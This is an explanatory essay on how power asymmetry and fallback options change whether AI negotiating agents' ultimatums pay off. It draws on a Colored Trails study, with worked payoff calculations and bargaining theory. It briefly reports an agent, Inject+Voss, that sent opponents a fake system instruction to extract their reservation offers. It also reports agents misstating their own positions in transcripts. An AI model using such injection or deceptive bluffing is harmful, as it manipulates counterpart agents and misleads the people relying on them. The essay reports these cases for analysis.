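# How power asymmetry between negotiating AI agents changes whether ultimatums work

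## What an ultimatum is and what it means to depend on the other side

An ultimatum is an offer that one party presents as final. If the other party rejects it, cooperation ends. Its effect depends considerably on what each party could get without a deal. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, bargain over points in Colored Trails, a board game in which players pay colored chips to cross colored squares. On board 53, one agent needed a single red chip to reach its goal, while the other had plenty of red chips and needed nothing. The agent with the red chips first asked for 20 points, turned down an offer of 5, and then held out for 18, which it received without giving any points in return.

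Both negotiators were AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. Agents like these already trade real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved the prices. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents for supplier deals at scale. At Maersk, however, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. An agent that needs such approval can call an offer final but doesn't have the authority to make it final.

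### Final offers and threats to leave

A full ultimatum combines a claim that the terms will not change with a threat to withdraw cooperation if the other side refuses them. In real conversations, one often appears without the other, and Wyse and colleagues counted a message as a take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum if it contained either. In their own example, the Chinese model Qwen-3-235B invited a counterproposal, so its terms were still open, but then threatened to leave: "I strictly benefit or I walk." On board 53, the agent with the red chips never said it would leave, but it kept repeating the same terms and pointed out that the other agent could not reach its goal alone.

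A threat to leave works only if the listener believes it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls a threat empty if the speaker would not want to carry it out when the time came, and advises negotiators to ignore such threats. Whether a threat to leave is empty depends on what the speaker would get by leaving.

### Fallback, surplus and impasse

A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks produce no agreement. Economists usually call it the outside option, and negotiation teachers call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ranks models by negotiating skill, measures each party's gain from an agreement against its fallback. If an agreement is worth u₁ to one party and u₂ to the other, and their fallbacks are worth b₁ and b₂, the parties gain u₁ − b₁ and u₂ − b₂. The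 sum of those gains is the surplus, the amount the agreement adds to the two fallbacks combined.

In Muthoo's example, Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000 for it. At a price of £60,000, each gains £10,000. At £69,000, she gains £19,000 and he gains £1,000. The price changes how they split the £20,000 surplus but not its size.

The same accounting suggests that on board 53, the agent that paid 18 points for the red chip kept most of what the deal created. A player who reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for every unspent chip, and a player who did not scored nothing. If both agents had routes of six moves, the shortest possible, the agent that could finish alone would score 70 without a deal and the other would score 0. With the red chip handed over, they would score 140 between them, a surplus of 70 points. The chip's owner would gain 13 of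 those points, the payment of 18 less the 5 that the chip was worth to it, and the agent that paid would gain the remaining 57. The rules capped any payment at 20 points, so the paying agent kept this much even though it conceded nearly everything that was open to negotiation.

Talks that end without an agreement have reached an impasse. An impasse wastes any surplus the two sides could have shared, but it is the right result when there was none, and a competent negotiator should be able to recognize that. Zhu and colleagues screened candidate models with a purchase in which no terms could suit both sides, and required them to walk away reliably.

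### Who needs whom

Wyse and colleagues sorted their boards by which players could finish without help, and the same sorting works for negotiations in general.

On some boards both sides are independent, meaning each can reach its goal with what it already has, so neither loses much if they fail to agree. On one such board, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, announced that if the other player refused its final offer, it would go on alone and the other player would score 0 points. The prediction of 0 points was false, because the other player could also reach its goal alone.

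Board 53 is a case of one-sided dependence, in which one party (the independent side) can reach its goal alone and the other (the dependent side) cannot. If they reach no deal, the independent side loses only its part of the surplus, but the dependent side fails to reach its goal. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes the MIT negotiation researcher Jared Curhan on a possible consequence, which is that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. Curhan offered the remark as a caveat to a study that generally favored warm negotiators. The independent side on board 53 still stood to gain about 13 points that it would lose by walking away, which gave the dependent side a little to bargain with.

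Under mutual dependence, neither party can reach its goal without the other, so an agent that threatens to end cooperation puts its own goal at risk as well as its counterpart's.

These categories describe a party's fallback only roughly. A party is independent if its fallback is good enough to meet its goal, however much better a deal would be. In Colored Trails, a player either reaches the goal or scores nothing, so the line between needing help and not needing it is sharp, but Aruna's need for Mohan is a matter of degree. If another buyer has offered her £55,000, she can do without him, but less comfortably than if the offer were £65,000.

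### The ultimatum game

An ultimatum gets only part of its power from the other side's dependence, as the standard economic model of an ultimatum shows. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) describes this model, the ultimatum game, in which two people have a sum of money c to divide. Person 1 offers person 2 an amount x. If person 2 accepts, person 1 keeps c − x and person 2 gets x. If person 2 refuses, both get nothing, and there is no second offer. Each person cares only about their own money.

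Economists solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Person 2 decides last and accepts any offer above zero, because refusing leaves them with nothing. An offer of exactly zero leaves person 2 indifferent, so they could sensibly plan either to accept every offer or to refuse only zero. If person 2 accepts every offer, person 1 does best by offering zero. But if person 2 refuses zero, person 1 has no best offer, because they could halve any positive offer and person 2 would still accept. The only solution is therefore that person 1 offers nothing and person 2 accepts every offer. (If the money comes in whole cents, an offer of one cent can also be a solution.) Such a pair of plans is called a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each plan is the best available at every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

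In the textbook solution, person 2 can't do better by vowing to refuse anything below, say, 40 out of 100. If person 1 believed the vow, the best reply would be to offer 40. But as lecture notes from UC San Diego explain, a plan to refuse helps only if it changes what person 1 offers. Once the offer is on the table, refusing it just costs person 2 money, so the vow is an empty threat. Human players often refuse low offers, so the solution predicts their behavior poorly, but it isolates one source of power.

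Person 1 takes the whole sum, which Osborne attributes to the "one-sided structure of the game", in which person 1 has the right to make the last offer and person 2 can only respond to it. A difference in dependence cannot explain this result, because both players get zero if they fail to agree and so depend on each other equally.

Suppose each person has a fallback, which is what they get if there is no deal: b₁ for person 1 and b₂ for person 2. Person 2 accepts any offer of at least b₂, so person 1 offers b₂ and keeps the rest of the total, c − b₂. Person 1's own fallback doesn't affect this split. It only determines whether person 1 wants a deal, which is the case when c − b₂ is greater than b₁. For example, if the total is 100 and person 2 has no fallback, person 1 offers nothing and keeps 100, whether person 1 could get 60 elsewhere or nothing.

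Osborne uses a variant from politics to show that the responder's fallback matters. A committee proposes a change to a law, and the legislature may accept or reject it but not amend it. If the legislature rejects it, the existing law stands. The possible laws lie on a line, with the legislature's favorite at 0 and the committee's at 10. If the existing law is at −8, the legislature will accept any proposal from −8 to 8, so the committee gets 8. If the existing law is at −2, the committee can get no more than 2. The committee has the same right to propose in both cases, but it gets less in the second because the existing law is closer to the legislature's favorite, which makes rejection less bad for the legislature.

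Osborne notes that the outcome can also become less one-sided if person 2 can make a counteroffer. Suppose that a refusal shrinks the sum from 100 to 60 and that person 2 then makes the final offer. By the reasoning above, person 2 would take all 60, so person 1 must offer 60 at the outset and keeps 40. If the delay did not shrink the sum, person 2 could hold out for the full 100. The advantage therefore lies with whoever makes the last offer, but the more the sum shrinks before that offer, the smaller the advantage.

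### Power that does not come from dependence

The teaching site Game Theory 101 lists eight sources of bargaining power, including outside options, the power to propose, patience, knowledge of the other side's minimum, and credible commitments. A commitment here is a step that makes backing down impossible or damaging, so that the other side believes the threat.

Patience can shift a price a long way without changing either side's fallback. Aruna values her house at £50,000 and Mohan values it at £70,000. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to settle at about £60,000. If Mohan needs a house desperately and Aruna is in no hurry, the price rises to something like £69,000, even though both still value the house as before. Parties can prepare to wait longer for an agreement. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund and a firm that stockpiles finished goods. Neither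 reserve is much of a guide to where its owner would end up if the talks failed for good.

On board 53, the dependent agent asked to pay 15 points but said in the same message that it was prepared to agree to 18, so the other agent had no reason to accept less. Some agents try to get their opponents to reveal this kind of information. In a tournament described by MIT Sloan, an agent named Inject+Voss sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. The message assured them that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. The agent was very good at claiming value for itself.

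An agent's ability also affects the deal, separately from its owner's alternatives. Anthropic ran parallel versions of its office market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and others had the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The owners' alternatives were the same in every version. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold more than once, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Zhu and colleagues make a similar separation in their rankings, with one term for the difference in skill between two models, one for speaking first, and one for any advantage that comes with a role in the scenario.

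Several of these sources can contribute to a single result. The agent that won 18 to 0 was the independent side, but it had also made the opening offer and had learned what its counterpart would accept. In Wyse and colleagues' experiments, the same player always opened the contract talks, and it won around 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where it had no structural advantage.

The right to make the last offer is the hardest of these sources to carry over from the ultimatum game to a conversation between agents. The game's rules make the offer final, so person 1 does not have to convince anybody. The agents on board 53 had up to eight turns, and either could answer a "final" offer with another proposal. In open talks, an agent has to make the other side believe that no better offer is coming. A good fallback is one of the few things that can make this believable, because an agent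 that can finish alone gives up little by ending the talks.

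## How a fallback changes what an ultimatum can gain and lose

If the other side accepts an ultimatum, the agent that made it gets better terms than a milder offer would have brought, but if the other side refuses, the agent gets only its fallback. The better the fallback, the greater the risk of refusal worth taking.

### The break-even refusal rate

Suppose an agent has to choose between two offers. One is a safe deal worth s, which the other side is certain to accept. The other is an ultimatum, worth a larger amount u if the other side accepts it. If the other side refuses, the agent gets its fallback d, which is worth less than s. If q is the chance of refusal, the ultimatum is worth on average

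(1 − q)u + qd.

The ultimatum pays if this average is greater than s, which happens when

q < (u − s)/(u − d).

The fraction on the right is the break-even refusal rate. The numerator, u − s, is the extra amount a successful ultimatum wins. The denominator is that amount plus the loss if the agent ends up with its fallback instead of the safe deal, s − d. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even rate is 50%. As the fallback gets closer to the safe deal, the agent has less to lose and the break-even rate climbs toward 100%.

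Scores from Wyse and colleagues' game can be used for this calculation, though they did not make it themselves. On board 53, the independent side had a fallback of 70 and negotiated 18 points for a chip worth 5, which would leave it with 83. Suppose it could have been sure of getting 10 points for the chip instead, which would leave it with 75. Then s is 75, u is 83 and d is 70, and the break-even rate is 8/13, or about 62%. The agent could therefore do better by demanding 18 even if a refusal were more likely than not.

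On the mutually dependent boards, each player needs two chips from the other. If they swap two for two and take the shortest routes, each finishes with 70 points. Suppose one player insists on 8 points beyond the swap, and a refusal leaves both short of the goal. Then s is 70, u is 78 and d is 0, so the break-even rate is 8/78, or about 10%. The player making the ultimatum again stands to gain 8 points, but now risks losing 70 instead of 5.

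The two sides of a single negotiation can differ in the same way. The dependent agent on board 53 ended with 57 points after paying 18. If it had insisted on paying 10, it would have ended with 65, or with nothing if the other agent had refused. Its break-even rate was therefore 8/65, or about 12%, a fifth of the other agent's rate for the same 8 points.

Asking for more doesn't help a mutually dependent agent much. The rules let it demand at most 20 points in return for nothing, which would bring its score to 90 and its break-even refusal rate to 22%. Even if it could take all 140 points on the board, an ultimatum would raise its expected score only if the chance of refusal were below 50%.

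### What is left after the talks fail

A fallback of 0 is too low for the game the agents played, because players could still trade as they moved across the board after contract talks failed. In games without contracts, both players reached the goal 61% of the time on mutually dependent boards. If a player scores 70 when both reach the goal and 0 otherwise, its fallback is about 43 and its break-even rate rises to 23%.

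That figure is an average over six models, whose scores varied widely. Without contracts, two copies of Haiku 4.5 averaged 70 points each on these boards, compared with 61 for two copies of GPT-4.1 and about 6 for two copies of Qwen-3-30B, the smaller of the two Qwen models. In these games, the players could only promise to pay for each other's moves, and they sometimes broke their promises. In another version, they swapped chips immediately, and the average score without a contract was about 65.

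| Situation | Safe deal | Accepted ultimatum | Fallback | Break-even refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided dependence, independent side | 75 | 83 | 70 | 62% |
| One-sided dependence, dependent side | 57 | 65 | 0 | 12% |
| Mutual dependence, no trade after failed talks | 70 | 78 | 0 | 10% |
| Mutual dependence, Qwen-3-30B | 70 | 78 | 6 | 11% |
| Mutual dependence, average of six models | 70 | 78 | 43 | 23% |
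| Mutual dependence, GPT-4.1 | 70 | 78 | 61 | 47% |
| Mutual dependence, chips swapped on the spot | 70 | 78 | 65 | 62% |
| Mutual dependence, Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 78 | 70 | 100% |

When players could swap chips on the spot, a mutually dependent agent had the same break-even rate as the independent side on board 53. It still needed its partner to finish, but the two could trade without a contract. The higher fallbacks in the table all assume that the two agents keep trading after the refusal. An agent that meant its ultimatum would stop cooperating, and its fallback would drop back to 0. A mutually dependent agent can therefore tolerate frequent refusals only if it is bluffing.

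The table also assumes that a signed deal gets both agents to the goal. That is far too optimistic for Qwen-3-30B, because two copies of it averaged only 9 points each on these boards even when they could negotiate a contract over points.

### How large is the risk?

The formula treats the safe deal as certain, but the other side can refuse a modest offer too. If the modest offer fails with probability r, the ultimatum has the higher expected payoff when q is below 1 − (1 − r)(s − d)/(u − d). With r at 10%, the limit on q rises from 10% to 19% for the mutually dependent agent with no fallback, and from 62% to 65% for the independent side. The mutually dependent agent therefore gains from an ultimatum only if it adds less than 9 percentage points to the risk of refusal it already faces with the modest offer.

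The chance of refusal also depends on how much the agent asks for. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models this with two players who each choose how tough to be, where more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. Identical players get half each, and if one player is more risk-averse, that player gets less.

In Colored Trails, suppose each point an agent demands beyond the safe deal raises the chance of refusal by 2 percentage points. The independent agent loses about 5 points if refused, so demanding one more point adds an expected loss of about 0.1 points. That is less than the point it hopes to win, so it should keep raising its demand up to the 20-point cap. The mutually dependent agent with no fallback loses about 70 points if refused, so the same demand adds an expected loss of about 1.4 points. That is more than it hopes to win, so it should demand nothing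 beyond the safe deal.

An agent can work out its break-even rate from its own position, but to estimate the actual chance of refusal it needs to know what the other side would lose. In Zhu and colleagues' scenarios, each side's fallback is private, so the agent has to guess. In Colored Trails, the agent can usually see what the other side would lose. The dependent agent on board 53 would have lost 57 points by refusing to give up 18. A mutually dependent agent facing a demand for 8 points would lose 62 by refusing.

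A responder that cares only about its score should accept both of these demands, but real responders sometimes refuse, for example because they misread the offer, object to its unfairness or have made a threat of their own. Under mutual dependence, the break-even rate is so low that even a small chance of refusal makes the ultimatum a bad bet.

### Nash's solution: splitting the surplus

The break-even rate is calculated with the safe deal held fixed. But a fallback can improve the terms an agent gets without an ultimatum, and economists have two well-known rules for predicting by how much.

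The older rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash gave the outcome in which two people do not cooperate a value of zero for both, so that every deal's value to a person is a gain over that person's fallback. He then listed conditions that the agreed deal should satisfy:

- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are identical, they gain equally, because Nash assumed equal bargaining skill.
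- If the two would agree on a deal when they have many options, they would still agree on it if some of the other options disappeared.

Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of one person's values by the same number should not change the deal either. Nash proved that only the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains meets all these conditions.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have some belongings to barter and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. With the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. When people can also pay each other, Nash's solution is for them to choose the exchange with the largest total gain and use money to divide that gain equally. If the values in the example were amounts of money, Bill would keep the ball, which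 he values more than Jack does. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and Bill would pay Jack 5 so that each gained 9.

When money or points can change hands freely, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. On a board with 140 total points and fallbacks of 70 and 0, the surplus is 70. The independent side gets 70 + 35 = 105, and the dependent side gets 35. Each extra point of fallback adds half a point to that side's share, however low the fallback is.

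### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's solution identifies a deal without describing the haggling that leads to it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling in 1982. In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a total. Either can refuse and make a counterproposal, and each refusal shrinks the total by a fixed proportion. Unlike the ultimatum game, the model has no last offer.

Suppose each refusal shrinks the total by 10%, and let x be the share a proposer can expect. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x of the smaller total, which equals 0.9x of the current one. The current proposer must therefore offer 0.9x and keeps 1 − 0.9x. Since every proposer is in the same position, x = 1 − 0.9x, so x is 1/1.9, or about 53%. With 140 points to divide, the first proposer gets 74 and the other party gets 66.

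If each refusal shrinks the total by only 1%, the first proposer gets just over 70. As the loss from each refusal approaches zero, the first proposer's advantage disappears and the split approaches even. A "final" offer in this model has no more effect than any other offer, because the party that made it would rather hear a counteroffer than end the talks with nothing.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this kind of haggling to Nash's solution. Bargainers want to settle quickly in one of its models because they are impatient, and in another because the talks might break down before they agree. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided that the modeler chooses the right no-deal point for each case.

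The choice of that point determines how much a fallback is worth. If talks can collapse against both parties' wishes, each may end up with its fallback, so the fallback belongs in the calculation from the start. But if talks end only when someone chooses to leave, a party will use its fallback only if leaving is better than continuing to bargain.

### The outside-option principle

This second case leads to the outside-option principle, under which a fallback changes the deal only if it beats what its owner would get by bargaining. Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing 140 points, so each can expect 70. If one of them has a fallback of 40, its threat to leave isn't credible, because it would get 30 points less by leaving. If the fallback is 90, the threat is credible, and the other party has to offer 90 to keep it from leaving. The other party doesn't have to offer more, because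 at 90 its counterpart gains nothing by leaving.

The two rules give the party with the fallback quite different scores:

| Fallback | Fallback plus half the surplus | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 90 | 70 |
| 70 | 105 | 70 |
| 90 | 115 | 90 |
| 120 | 130 | 120 |

For a board with fallbacks of 70 and 0, the outside-option principle gives each side 70. The independent side gets only what it could have scored alone, while the dependent side gets the whole surplus. The rules differ by 35 points here, the largest gap possible with 140 points to divide.

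In Aruna's house sale, she and Mohan were equally patient and bargained to a price of £60,000, £10,000 below his limit. If another buyer offers her £55,000, the outside-option principle leaves Mohan's price at £60,000, because she would be foolish to take the lower offer. Splitting the surplus would raise his price to £62,500. If the other buyer offers £65,000, Mohan must match it under the outside-option principle, but splitting the surplus would raise his price to £67,500.

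The choice between these rules also changes what an ultimatum risks. Under the outside-option principle, the independent side with a fallback of 70 gets only 70 from ordinary bargaining, so it loses nothing if its ultimatum is refused, and its break-even rate is 100%. If the parties would otherwise split the surplus, the independent side already expects 105. An ultimatum for 8 points more would put 35 points at risk, so its break-even rate would be only 8/43, or 19%. The dependent side would also have 35 points at risk, so its break-even rate would be the same. The independent side's fallback would then give it a much better deal but no advantage in making ultimatums.

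The rates of 62% and 12% on board 53 are so far apart because the independent side's share of the surplus was small. The 20-point cap on payments helped to keep it small by limiting that side's score to 85 and putting 105 out of reach. With this cap, Nash's solution predicts a payment of the full 20 points, because the product of the two gains keeps rising until the payment reaches 40. The outside-option principle predicts a payment of about 5, just enough to make up for the chip. The actual payment was 18, much closer to Nash's prediction, but Wyse and colleagues chose this game to show an aggressive approach succeeding, so we can infer little from it about how agents usually bargain.

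The outside-option principle is also less reliable when the fallback is another negotiation. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the item at 100 and the other at 70, the principle predicts that the first buyer will pay 70. If the second buyer values it at 40, the predicted price is 50. These predictions hold if the players respond only to their current situation. If they can also respond to earlier behavior, any price from 50 to 100 is possible when the players are very patient, and so is costly delay. An agent that can turn to a rival supplier may therefore have a fallback whose value cannot be calculated in advance.

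### Testing the two rules on people

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) ran a laboratory test of two predictions about how a fallback affects a deal. The conventional approach, which they objected to, treats the fallback as the no-deal point in Nash's solution, so any improvement in the fallback improves its owner's deal. Their own analysis, which modelled bargaining as a sequence of moves, predicted that a fallback would make no difference unless its owner would take it. This prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

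Later results fit the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied in combination the cost of delay, the fallbacks, the chance that the talks would end, and which player moved first. The players' behavior largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without a fallback demanded more than predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. However, behavior tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference, so the theory predicted the direction of an effect better than the size of each player's share.

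Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that people respond less to the strength of their bargaining positions than theory predicts. This was true even though participants had to earn their fallbacks, which could have made them feel more entitled to use them, and even though one participant's fallback was worth more than half of the total in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal.

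An independent side with a fallback of 70 out of 140 is at the edge of this condition. It loses nothing by accepting an equal split, so a norm of equal sharing would lead to the same result as the outside-option principle. If such an agent settled for 70 in an experiment, the result would not show whether it was bargaining shrewdly or just liked equal shares.

### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

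Sociologists approached the same question without trying to predict a price. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship, not a person, since someone can dominate one partner and defer to another. He defined A's dependence on B as increasing with how much A wants the goals that B controls and decreasing with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. For example, a home builder depends more on a lender if the builder badly wants the house, and less if other lenders will lend.

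Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. His central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A. Each side has some power over the other, and the stronger side's power advantage is the difference between the two.

In these terms, a fallback is how easily a party can reach its goal elsewhere. Scoring on board 53 was identical for both agents, so they had the same reason to want the goal. One had more power only because it could reach the goal alone.

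The theory also distinguishes two situations in which neither player has a power advantage. On boards where both players are independent, neither can do the other much harm, but on boards where they depend on each other, each can make the other lose its whole score. Emerson argued that equal power does not cancel out, because each party "may continue to exert profound control over the other."

Emerson's theory conflicts with the outside-option principle on weak fallbacks. In Emerson's theory, a dependent party that finds an alternative slightly better than nothing becomes less dependent, and its partner loses some power. Under the outside-option principle, the alternative changes nothing until it is good enough to take. Emerson left the exact relationship between dependence and its two causes to experiments, so his theory does not specify how much a given fallback should be worth.

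He also thought that unequal relationships are unstable, because the stronger side is tempted to use its power, and using it gives the weaker side a reason to change the relationship. The weaker side can do this in four ways: by caring less about its goal, finding another way to reach it, giving the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or joining with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives.

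Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side merely makes the stronger side's demands less painful to meet. A supplier that finds a second buyer has improved its fallback, but one that becomes more efficient so that it can afford a buyer's price cut is just as exposed to that buyer's next ultimatum.

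## The same ultimatum under one-sided and mutual dependence

Wyse and colleagues recorded the outcomes of AI agents' ultimatums on boards where only one side needed the deal and on boards where both did. On the one-sided boards, agents that didn't need the deal and issued an ultimatum got contracts that promised them 7.4 more points, on average, than they promised in return. Being able to walk away may explain this advantage, but so may speaking first, which the independent side did in every negotiation. Some models also rarely collected the points they had negotiated.

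### The board and the players

The benchmark, CT-Bench, is a two-player version of Colored Trails. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced the original game in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (2004). Their first experiments compared a board where every player needed help with a board where a single player could finish alone.

In CT-Bench, both players start in one corner of a 4 by 4 board and try to reach the opposite corner, moving one square at a time and never diagonally. Each move uses up a chip of the new square's color. The start and the goal are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. The red player starts with 14 red chips and two green ones, and the blue player with 14 blue and two green, so a player can finish alone only if a path of its own color leads to the goal.

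These rules allow 3,432 different boards. For each board, a program searched all the routes to find the one that left each player short of the fewest chips. Wyse and colleagues used the results to sort the boards by dependence and chose 80 for the benchmark. Both players are independent on 20 boards, both are dependent on 20, and only one is dependent on the remaining 40, which the paper calls asymmetric. The red player is always the independent one on the asymmetric boards.

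The six models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-3-235B, Qwen-3-30B, and Meta's Llama Maverick and Llama Scout. In almost all the games, two copies of the same model played each other. Each model played every board once with each type of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played each combination five times. Excluding GPT-4.1's repeats, the six models played 240 one-sided games and 120 mutually dependent games with contracts over points, the contract type used for the 7.4-point figure.

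The agents' instructions included the best route for each player and the chips it required, so the agents did not have to work out who needed whom. The instructions began, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score," and told each agent to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit and otherwise to ignore the other player. Wyse and colleagues added this wording to discourage the models from being too generous.

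That wording probably encouraged ultimatums. When Qwen-3-235B wrote that it would either strictly benefit or walk away, it was nearly repeating its instructions. How often models make such threats in CT-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would make them for an ordinary user.

People in a similar position behaved differently in the original game. Grosz and colleagues' students were also supposed to maximize their own scores, yet only 11% of those who could finish alone stayed out of trading altogether, compared with 81% of the computer agents in that position, which other students had programmed for the game. Students who needed no help were also more likely than dependent ones to give chips away for nothing.

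### What the agents could agree on

Before moving, the two agents had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract, which took one of three forms:

- In a points contract, each player promised to pay the other between 0 and 20 points if it reached its own goal.
- In a coded tile contract, the players listed particular squares and agreed who would pay for whose move onto each one. The game then enforced the list.
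- In a natural-language tile contract, the players made the same kind of agreement in ordinary prose. Another copy of Qwen-3-235B acted as judge and decided whether each move fell under it.

The judge made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, but the natural-language contracts still did harm on the mutually dependent boards. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded tile contract. Each player needed two chips from the other, and both kinds of tile contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. The players had to trade for the rest, and those with natural-language contracts traded less. When they declined a trade, they usually said the contract made it unnecessary.

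A points contract leaves even more to later trading. It gives the independent side a reason to help, because the dependent partner hands over points only if it finishes, but it transfers no chips. In the main version of the game, the red player still had to agree to spend a chip on the blue player's move onto a red square, and then keep that promise.

### Counting ultimatums and net points

Wyse and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, identify ten negotiating tactics in the transcripts. These included ultimatums, deadline pressure, extreme opening demands, small step-by-step concessions, appeals to fairness, and "power exploitation", which means arguing that the other player is more dependent. An agent could use several tactics in one negotiation.

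Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. The two Llama models used the other side's dependence as an argument in 17.5% of their contracts, compared with 54% for the other four models.

Some of the paper's categories are hard to tell apart. Its example of deadline pressure is Haiku 4.5's "final offer" to another independent player, backed by a threat to go on alone. That message mentions no deadline and fits the paper's definition of an ultimatum almost perfectly. If GPT-5-mini often labeled similar messages as deadline pressure, the deadline results include some ultimatums.

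Wyse and colleagues reported an error rate for the contract judge but none for the tactic labels. Evidence from another game suggests such labels are usable but imperfect. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared a language model's labels for eight tactics with those of experts and found moderate agreement. The model did best on socially obvious tactics such as apologies and compliments, and its labels matched the experts' more closely than paid crowd workers' labels did.

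For each points contract, Wyse and colleagues calculated a player's net points, which are the points the other player promises it minus the points it promises in return. If one player promises 18 points and the other promises none, the first has −18 net points and the second has +18. The two figures always sum to zero, so net points measure how the contract transfers points between the players, but not whether the deal made them better off together.

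They also leave out what agents lose after a refusal. Talks that end in an impasse produce no contract, so there is no promise to count. Even if the researchers had scored each impasse as zero, a mutually dependent agent that lost all 70 of its points would look the same as one that agreed to an even split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, measures how often talks end in agreement and how much of the available surplus the agents realize. Similar figures for each tactic in CT-Bench would show whether ultimatums were worth the risk.

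The only published evidence is the overall rate of agreement. In the main version of the game, players accepted 92% of points contracts, with rates from 80% for Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-4.1. These rates combine all three kinds of board and all tactics, so they don't show how often an ultimatum ended the talks.

### What happened to agents that applied pressure

Wyse and colleagues attribute the average of +7.4 net points to the power imbalance, which the independent side could use to extract better terms.

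The paper's text does not give the corresponding figure for ultimatums on mutually dependent boards. It therefore supports the claim that ultimatums were associated with good terms for the independent side, but it doesn't establish that they were associated with bad terms when both sides needed the deal.

The text does report both figures for deadline pressure, in which an agent uses the limited number of turns to push for acceptance. On mutually dependent boards, agents that used it gained an average of 1.3 net points, which is very small compared with the 70 points each player gets from an even swap. Deadline pressure would therefore be worth using only if it rarely led to refusals. The break-even refusal rate is about 2% if a failed negotiation leaves the agent with nothing, and about 5% if the players can still trade afterwards and do as well as the average pair without a contract.

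On one-sided boards, deadline pressure typically went with negative net points. This could mean that deadline threats work only between equals, or it could reflect which side used them. The dependent side usually loses points on these boards whatever it says, so any tactic that dependent agents use more often than independent ones will have a poor average. The text does not specify which side applied the deadline pressure.

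### Two negotiations between copies of GPT-4.1

The published transcript from board 53 shows how hard it is to credit a result to one tactic. The red player, which was the independent side, opened by demanding 20 points "because you need my reds and I don't need anything from you." Blue countered with 5, which would only have covered the chip's value. Red came down to 18 and invited blue to improve on that figure. Blue asked for 15 but revealed that it would accept 18. Red stuck to 18, and the two agreed with two of the eight turns unused.

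Only the red player's last message resembles an ultimatum, and by then the blue player had already conceded the point. The opening demand and the argument about dependence had moved the blue player from 5 to 15, so holding firm won at most 3 more points, for a total of 18. But all 18 points would count toward the average for every tactic that GPT-5-mini found in the red player's messages.

The blue player never mentioned that the red player also had something to lose. The red player would score 70 without a deal and 80 at a price of 15. If the blue player had made 15 its own final offer, the red player would have had to choose between gaining 10 points and gaining nothing.

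Wyse and colleagues also published a negotiation over a coded tile contract from board 24, where both players needed help. The red player proposed a swap that put some of the chips on the wrong squares. The blue player pointed out the mistakes and noted that it was two red chips short, but then said it needed nothing from the red player and could reach the goal by a longer route. That was false, because it could not reach the goal by any route on this board without help.

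The red player believed it and made what it called a final offer of two red chips and a green one for three blue chips. It said that if the blue player refused, both would go on alone, though neither could have finished that way. The blue player refused because one of the red chips was still assigned to the wrong square. It corrected the list and said that if the red player did not agree, "I walk and will simply finish alone." The red player accepted and admitted that it could not reach its goal otherwise.

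Each agent threatened to leave even though it would have lost everything by leaving. The threats had little visible effect on the terms. The red player's final offer already traded three chips for three, and the contract they signed also traded three chips for three. If both players had followed the routes they discussed, each would have finished with 70 points, the same as in an even swap. When the first "final" offer was refused, the agent that had made the offer kept talking, so the refusal did no damage.

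### How much of the gain came from the ultimatum?
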